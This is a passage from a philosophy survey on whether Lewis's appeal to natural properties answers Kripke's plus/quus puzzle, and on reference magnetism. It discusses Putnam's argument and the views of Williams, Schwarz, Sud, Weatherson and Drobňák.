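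The encyclopedia's objection is that a person who meant a deviant function but kept mistakenly giving the sum would have the same disposition. Reiland also reports an objection from Guardo, who asks why the dispositions without mistakes should determine content, rather than the wider set that includes mistakes. Naturalness could answer this, since addition is presumably more natural than whatever function matches all of a person's mistakes. Warren's account might therefore work better combined with Lewis's than as a replacement for it.

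### Whose standard counts?

Weatherson doubts that one ranking can serve both metaphysics and ordinary learning, and his examples include electrons as well as colours. Being an electron ranks very high in metaphysics, but we can generalise from one electron's mass to another's only if we already know that electrons are a natural kind. Weatherson argues that the ranking for learning is the one that matters to content, because charity means interpreting people as reasonable. He adds that in 1992 Lewis described Goodman's puzzle and Kripke's as the same puzzle.

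If Weatherson is right, the question is whether it is more reasonable to intend to add than to quadd. It doesn't matter which sets the numbers are, or whether addition has a short definition in terms of mass and charge. With a bound of 57, adding is obviously more reasonable, since anyone with piles of 68 and 57 coins who wants to know how many they have would be foolish to settle for 5. But if the bound is too high for anyone to reach, intending to quadd never puts the person at a disadvantage. Reasonable people would then need a bias towards addition that does not depend on its usefulness. Weatherson says that Lewis accepted some basic facts about what is rational, and the rationality of this bias could be one of them. The bias seems no more arbitrary than preferring green to grue, but the role of naturalness in explaining laws and duplicates no longer supports it.

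Williams considers how Lewis's followers could respond if definitional length turns out to be the wrong standard. They could say that biology, geology and other sciences have their own perfectly natural properties, which would shorten many definitions. Williams worries that the perfectly natural properties might then include beliefs, desires or even reference, which Lewis was trying to explain. This response would also do little to favour addition over quaddition unless arithmetic had its own natural relations, and Sider's objection applies to those.

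A defender of Lewis could instead treat "more natural than" as basic. Addition might then simply be more natural than quaddition, but this gives a sceptic who doubts the ranking no reason to accept it. Williams raises a technical problem about comparing whole interpretations. Suppose that interpretations A, B and C rank in that order for how natural a meaning they give "rock". For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. Then A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting words gives no winner. Lewis could add up definitional lengths to find one, but a bare ranking provides no numbers to add. The problem does not arise between two interpretations that differ only over "plus", but Lewis needed to compare interpretations that differ in many ways.

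Williams's remaining option is to measure eligibility by the interpreter's own language or concepts. He uses English as a deliberately extreme example. Addition would then be eligible because English has a word for it. But if French speakers use "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, this standard wrongly favours interpreting their word as "green". It would also give poor results for aliens who talk about things that English has no words for. And there seems to be no good reason to choose English over Mandarin. Williams thinks that such an arbitrary standard might be tolerable, but only if reference explains nothing.

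A standard that depends on the interpreter's own basic vocabulary is a bad fit for Lewis's answer to Kripke. Imagine people whose basic arithmetical word stands for #, a function that agrees with addition on small numbers, and who have to define addition as # with exceptions. By their standard, someone who has only added small numbers means # by "plus", and by ours the same person means addition. Kripke's sceptic could accept both verdicts, because neither identifies a fact about what the person meant that is independent of who is interpreting them.

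## Reference magnetism: extending the answer from thoughts to words

Kripke's puzzle is about a word, but Lewis answered it with a theory of intentions. Many philosophers have since applied naturalness to words directly, a view called reference magnetism. On this view, "plus" means addition because addition fits the way people use the word and is more natural than quaddition. The view comes from Lewis's reply to a different puzzle, which Hilary Putnam raised in the late 1970s.

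### Putnam's argument and "just more theory"

Putnam argued that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false. Lewis thought the argument refuted global descriptivism, his name for the view that words refer to whatever makes our total theory true. A theorem of logic guarantees that any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, provided the world contains enough things. "Electron" might have to stand for an odd collection of fish and teapots, but under global descriptivism we have no reason to call that interpretation wrong. So the theory comes out true, whatever else the world is like.

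We can also reassign referents without changing the circumstances in which any sentence is true. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives the example of swapping a person called Billy with the Taj Mahal. Each is the other's partner, and everything else is its own partner. On the deviant interpretation, every name refers to the partner of its usual referent, so "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal. Every predicate applies to the things whose partners it usually applies to, so "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal if Billy runs. The two changes cancel out, so "Billy runs" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and the same holds for every other sentence.

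Lewis replied that reference has a further constraint, an idea he credited to G. H. Merrill. "It takes two to make a reference", he wrote, and some things are more eligible to be referred to than others because they are more natural. The things that run are a more natural class than the things whose partners run, so the constraint favors the standard interpretation over the deviant one.

Putnam had already objected to proposals like this. He argued that adding "words refer to natural things" to our theory just adds more theory, and a deviant interpretation can make the new sentence true by reinterpreting "refer" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to assign natural referents, not make that sentence true. An interpretation that assigns "cat" a miscellaneous class therefore breaks Lewis's rule, whatever it assigns to "natural". This reply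 seems right, although it will not convince anyone who doubts that classes differ in naturalness.

### Why Putnam's puzzle is not Kripke's

Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* defines reference magnetism as the claim that the intended interpretation is the one that best combines eligibility and fit. Eligibility depends on how natural the meanings of the basic words are. Fit depends on how well the resulting meanings of whole sentences match people's dispositions to use those sentences.

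The two puzzles raise problems for different parts of a simpler theory that omits eligibility. Quaddition changes the truth conditions of some sentences. If "plus" means quaddition, then "68 plus 57 is 125" is false. The sceptic relies on people not having used that sentence, or makes quaddition differ from addition only for numbers so large that people never could use the affected sentences. Putnam's reassignments can leave the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged, whether or not anyone has used it. So an improved theory of dispositions might answer Kripke without helping against Putnam, because even someone disposed to answer every possible sum correctly would have dispositions that fit the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal.

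Reference magnetism promises to deal with both, since quaddition and the swapped referents are less natural than their rivals. Williams also describes evidence for it that doesn't depend on sceptical puzzles. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the way physicists used "mass" before the twentieth century fitted two quantities equally well, rest mass and a sum that also includes energy of motion. We now usually take Newton to have been talking about rest mass, which physicists find more interesting, so something besides usage seems to have favoured it. That need not have been naturalness alone, because physicists may have intended "mass" to stand for whichever quantity in the area was physically important.

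### Did Lewis believe it?

Schwarz argues that reference magnetism was never Lewis's own theory of words. From the 1960s onwards, Lewis explained language by conventions about whole sentences. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of each other. They have no such convention to mean London by "London". A grammar may assign "London" a city, a set of sets or something stranger, as long as it gives whole sentences the right truth conditions. Naturalness then affects words only through thought. It helps determine what people believe and expect, and their expectations determine what their sentences mean.

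Lewis's two papers on Putnam contain caveats that support this reading. In one he complained that Putnam had left out "the language of the pub", and in the other he said it would be better to start with thought. It was also not unusual for Lewis to defend a theory he didn't hold, and he once published an attack on one of his own theories under his cat's name.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, defend the magnetist reading. They say that, for Lewis, conventions fix the truth conditions of sentences but not the reference of words, which magnetism settles. They also cite his letters, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism.

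Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* by imagining a community whose only mistake is to believe that all birds breathe fire. If we look for natural referents that make their theory true, "breathe fire" could mean using air sacs to breathe, which is fairly natural and, in the example, true only of birds. Their theory would then contain no mistake, although by convention the sentence still says that birds breathe fire. In an earlier comment on his post, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride had said that a word's referent must be compatible with the conventional truth conditions, which would exclude the air sacs. Schwarz accepts that this view is coherent, but doubts that it solves any problem or that Lewis held it.

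The caveats make it very unlikely that Lewis accepted global descriptivism, even with naturalness added. It is less clear that he rejected every form of magnetism. Schwarz is 80 to 90 per cent confident in his own reading, but he points out the best evidence against it. In a footnote to "Many but Almost One" (1993), Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

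Weatherson takes the middle position that "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful heuristic but not Lewis's theory. It works when we already know most of a language and want to know whether "green" means green or grue. As a general theory, it faces a dilemma about what counts as use. If use is only what an observer could see and hear, then adding naturalness isn't enough to settle meaning. If use includes what speakers and hearers believe, then naturalness has already been used to settle what those beliefs are.

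The version of reference magnetism that Janssen-Lauret and MacBride defend can't answer Kripke by itself. It uses naturalness to choose between assignments of reference that give the same truth conditions, but addition and quaddition give different ones. Something else would have to settle the truth conditions of sentences about sums that nobody has done.

### Sentences that nobody uses

No convention gives a meaning to a very long sentence, such as a sum whose numerals take a lifetime to read, because nobody has expectations about when someone would utter it. Lewis took up this problem in "Meaning without Use" (1992). As Schwarz explains Lewis's answer, use settles the meanings of the sentences people use, and the right rules for the language are the ones that extend those meanings most naturally. The rules then settle the meanings of all the other sentences.

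Suppose one set of rules assigns addition to "plus" in every sentence, while another assigns it addition in sentences of up to a million words and quaddition in longer ones. Both give the right meanings for every sentence anyone will ever use. The second set is less natural because it needs an exception, so "plus" means addition in the longer sentences too.

Here Lewis did apply naturalness to language directly. Schwarz denies that this is magnetism, because Lewis compared rules for sentences, not the referents of words, and the rules matter only for sentences that are unusable in practice. Williams thinks Lewis's approach fits well with the magnetist picture, since the rules are part of the theory of a language and their simplicity counts too. Either way, the answer to Kripke again depends on addition being more natural than quaddition.

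### Do logical words need natural meanings?

Sider extended Kripke's puzzle to words like "everything". A person has used "everything" in finitely many sentences, so perhaps the word has a meaning that fits all of those uses but behaves bizarrely in new sentences. Ranking the meanings of predicates such as "green" and "dog" by naturalness does not help, because a deviant interpretation of "everything" can leave the meanings of all predicates unchanged. Sider concluded that the possible meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural.

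A critic could again appeal to dispositions, perhaps those of an idealised speaker who could use any sentence. Sud therefore offers two arguments in Putnam's style that use deviant interpretations which preserve the truth conditions of every sentence.

The first assumes that our language cannot express some proposition, even with variables that can stand for any object. This is plausible, since people without the word "know" or anything like it could not say that someone knows that grass is green, and our language presumably has similar gaps. Call one such proposition P. Sud treats "there is" as a function that takes a property and gives a proposition. For example, it takes being a dog and gives the proposition that there is a dog. The deviant "there is" works normally for every property except being such that P, for which it gives the proposition that monkeys fly. No predicate in our language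 expresses that property, so the difference never affects a sentence. All the predicates keep their usual meanings, so their naturalness can't rule out the deviant interpretation.

One might object that if variables can stand for properties, "x has y" will express almost anything, including P. Sud replies that it would be bizarre for determinate reference to depend on a debate about whether we can talk about properties as objects. One might also object that a logical word's meaning is just its role in inferences, which the deviant "there is" preserves. Sud finds it ad hoc to say this about logical words but not predicates, but the second argument avoids the issue.

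This one needs the stronger assumption that there is a perfectly natural property which no actual thing could have, and that our language cannot express what it would be for any merely possible thing to have it. Sud compares people in a world without quarks, who have no words for the properties that distinguish one kind of quark from another. We can then let a predicate that necessarily applies to nothing, such as "non-self-identical", stand for this alien property, and adjust "not", "or" and "there is" so that they treat the property as if nothing could have it. Every sentence keeps its truth conditions, because names refer only to actual things and the adjusted logical words cancel the difference everywhere else, but the predicate now has a wrong meaning that is perfectly natural.

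Sud concludes that anyone who accepts natural properties because of Putnam's argument should also accept natural meanings for logical words. That seems right, but someone who finds it incredible that "there is" has an objectively privileged meaning could take the two results as a reason to doubt magnetism instead. They could also wonder why indeterminacy that never affects a sentence should worry anyone. Still, privileged meanings for logical words would help the case for addition over quaddition, since the best version of that case described adding in logical terms.

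### Could we be talking about numbers?

We defined each deviant interpretation so far by starting with the ordinary interpretation and adding something, such as the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal. This is a good reason to expect deviant interpretations to be less natural, but it doesn't guarantee that they are, because one might also have a shorter definition. Williams describes a deviant interpretation whose definition does not start from the ordinary one.

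The logician Leon Henkin showed how to build an interpretation for any consistent theory in standard logic. For example, a theory might contain only the sentences "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". His method adds a name for an example of each, say "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the other thing. If "Fido" refers to 0, "Betsy" refers to 1, and "dog" applies only to 0, then both sentences are true and are about numbers.

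Williams applies this method to our total theory, understood as all the platitudes that people find too obvious to question:

1. Suppose that the platitudes are consistent and do not require there to be infinitely many things. We can then add that there are exactly n things, for some large enough number n.
2. Henkin's method gives an interpretation on which all of this is true of the numbers from 0 to n − 1.
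3. Since there are only n numbers, we can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The whole interpretation then has a finite definition, of length m at most.
4. On the ordinary interpretation, "dog" stands for dogs, and defining dogs in terms of quarks and electrons takes an enormously long definition.
5. Now imagine a world like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. The perfectly natural properties belong to the smaller particles, so the definition of a dog is longer still. We can add as many layers as we like.
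6. People in all these worlds accept the same platitudes, so the list of numbers still fits and still has length m. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation becomes longer than m, and the numbers win.

Williams uses "Pythagorean" for worlds where the best interpretation of people's words is one on which they refer to numbers. The people in these worlds behave just as we do, but their names for each other refer to numbers. That is hard to believe even of other worlds, and nobody knows whether our own has enough layers to be Pythagorean. Naturalness, which was supposed to secure the right referents, would secure the wrong ones in such a world. Counting some properties from biology and other sciences as perfectly natural would block the argument, but Williams thinks this is a lot of metaphysics to accept for the sake of a theory of meaning.

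Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, finds a gap at step 6. The list of numbers fits the platitudes however many layers there are, but its naturalness might still change, because it depends on the list's definition in perfectly natural terms. If those terms are physical, Williams has not shown that the definition stays at length m. If they are mathematical, comparing it with a physical definition is like comparing a high jump measured in centimetres with one measured in inches. Drobňák concludes that we can compare two interpretations only if we define both in the same fundamental terms.

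Williams anticipated part of this, and said that the argument needs only a finite definition of the mathematical vocabulary that does not vary between worlds. Drobňák's rule would also be awkward for Lewis's answer to Kripke, which compares the naturalness of addition and quaddition. Under that rule, neither function has any degree of naturalness unless it can be defined in physical terms.

Weatherson answers Williams by looking at what hearers do. O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. This makes sense if the sentence is about where the beer is, but not if it states a fact about numbers, which would be true wherever the beer was. Michael Morreau suggested that walking to the fridge might be a reply in some mathematical sign language. Weatherson then gives an example in which the response takes more effort. His family left Lower Manhattan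 with an infant when the mayor announced an evacuation before a hurricane, and nobody would do that just to make a remark about arithmetic.

This is a convincing reason to think that people aren't talking about numbers. But it defends Lewis's theory of conventions and thought, which Williams did not claim to refute, rather than the theory that meaning is fit with platitudes plus naturalness. It also doesn't rule out swapped referents. If "the beer" referred to the Taj Mahal and the predicates changed to match, Daniels could still learn from the sentence where to find the beer.

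### Why should naturalness matter to reference?

A magnetist needs a reason for the rule that more natural referents are favored, beyond our wanting them to be. Williams derives this rule from Lewis's general preference for simple theories, since a theory of a language is shorter when stated in perfectly natural terms if it assigns more natural referents.

As Williams points out, this derivation has the strange consequence that a theory becomes less simple as its subject matter becomes more complicated. But a linguist who learned that tigers have more complicated physics than anyone had realised would not think worse of the claim that "tiger" refers to tigers. Schwarz asks why we should want the meanings of words to be natural at all, rather than easy for linguists to work with. He also objects that magnetised global descriptivism hides meanings from competent speakers, although the point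 of a theory of meaning is to explain how they use their language.

Sider's answer, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), starts from the idea that what people's words refer to partly explains why they succeed. A relation that explains things should itself be fairly natural, and one that links "green" to grue things looks too gerrymandered. This is more promising than a bare rule, but a natural relation can still link people or words to unnatural things, as ownership, a simple enough relation, does.

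Williams later moved away from reference magnetism, and Sud notes that the theory Williams prefers in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) only mimics it in certain respects. On that theory, the correct interpretation of a person's thoughts is the one that makes the person most reasonable, much as in Lewis's account of thought. Natural properties then have an advantage only where it is reasonable to favour them. If "plus" gets its meaning in this way, Williams faces the same question that arises for Weatherson's reading of Lewis: why is it more reasonable to add than to quadd when the bound is out of reach?
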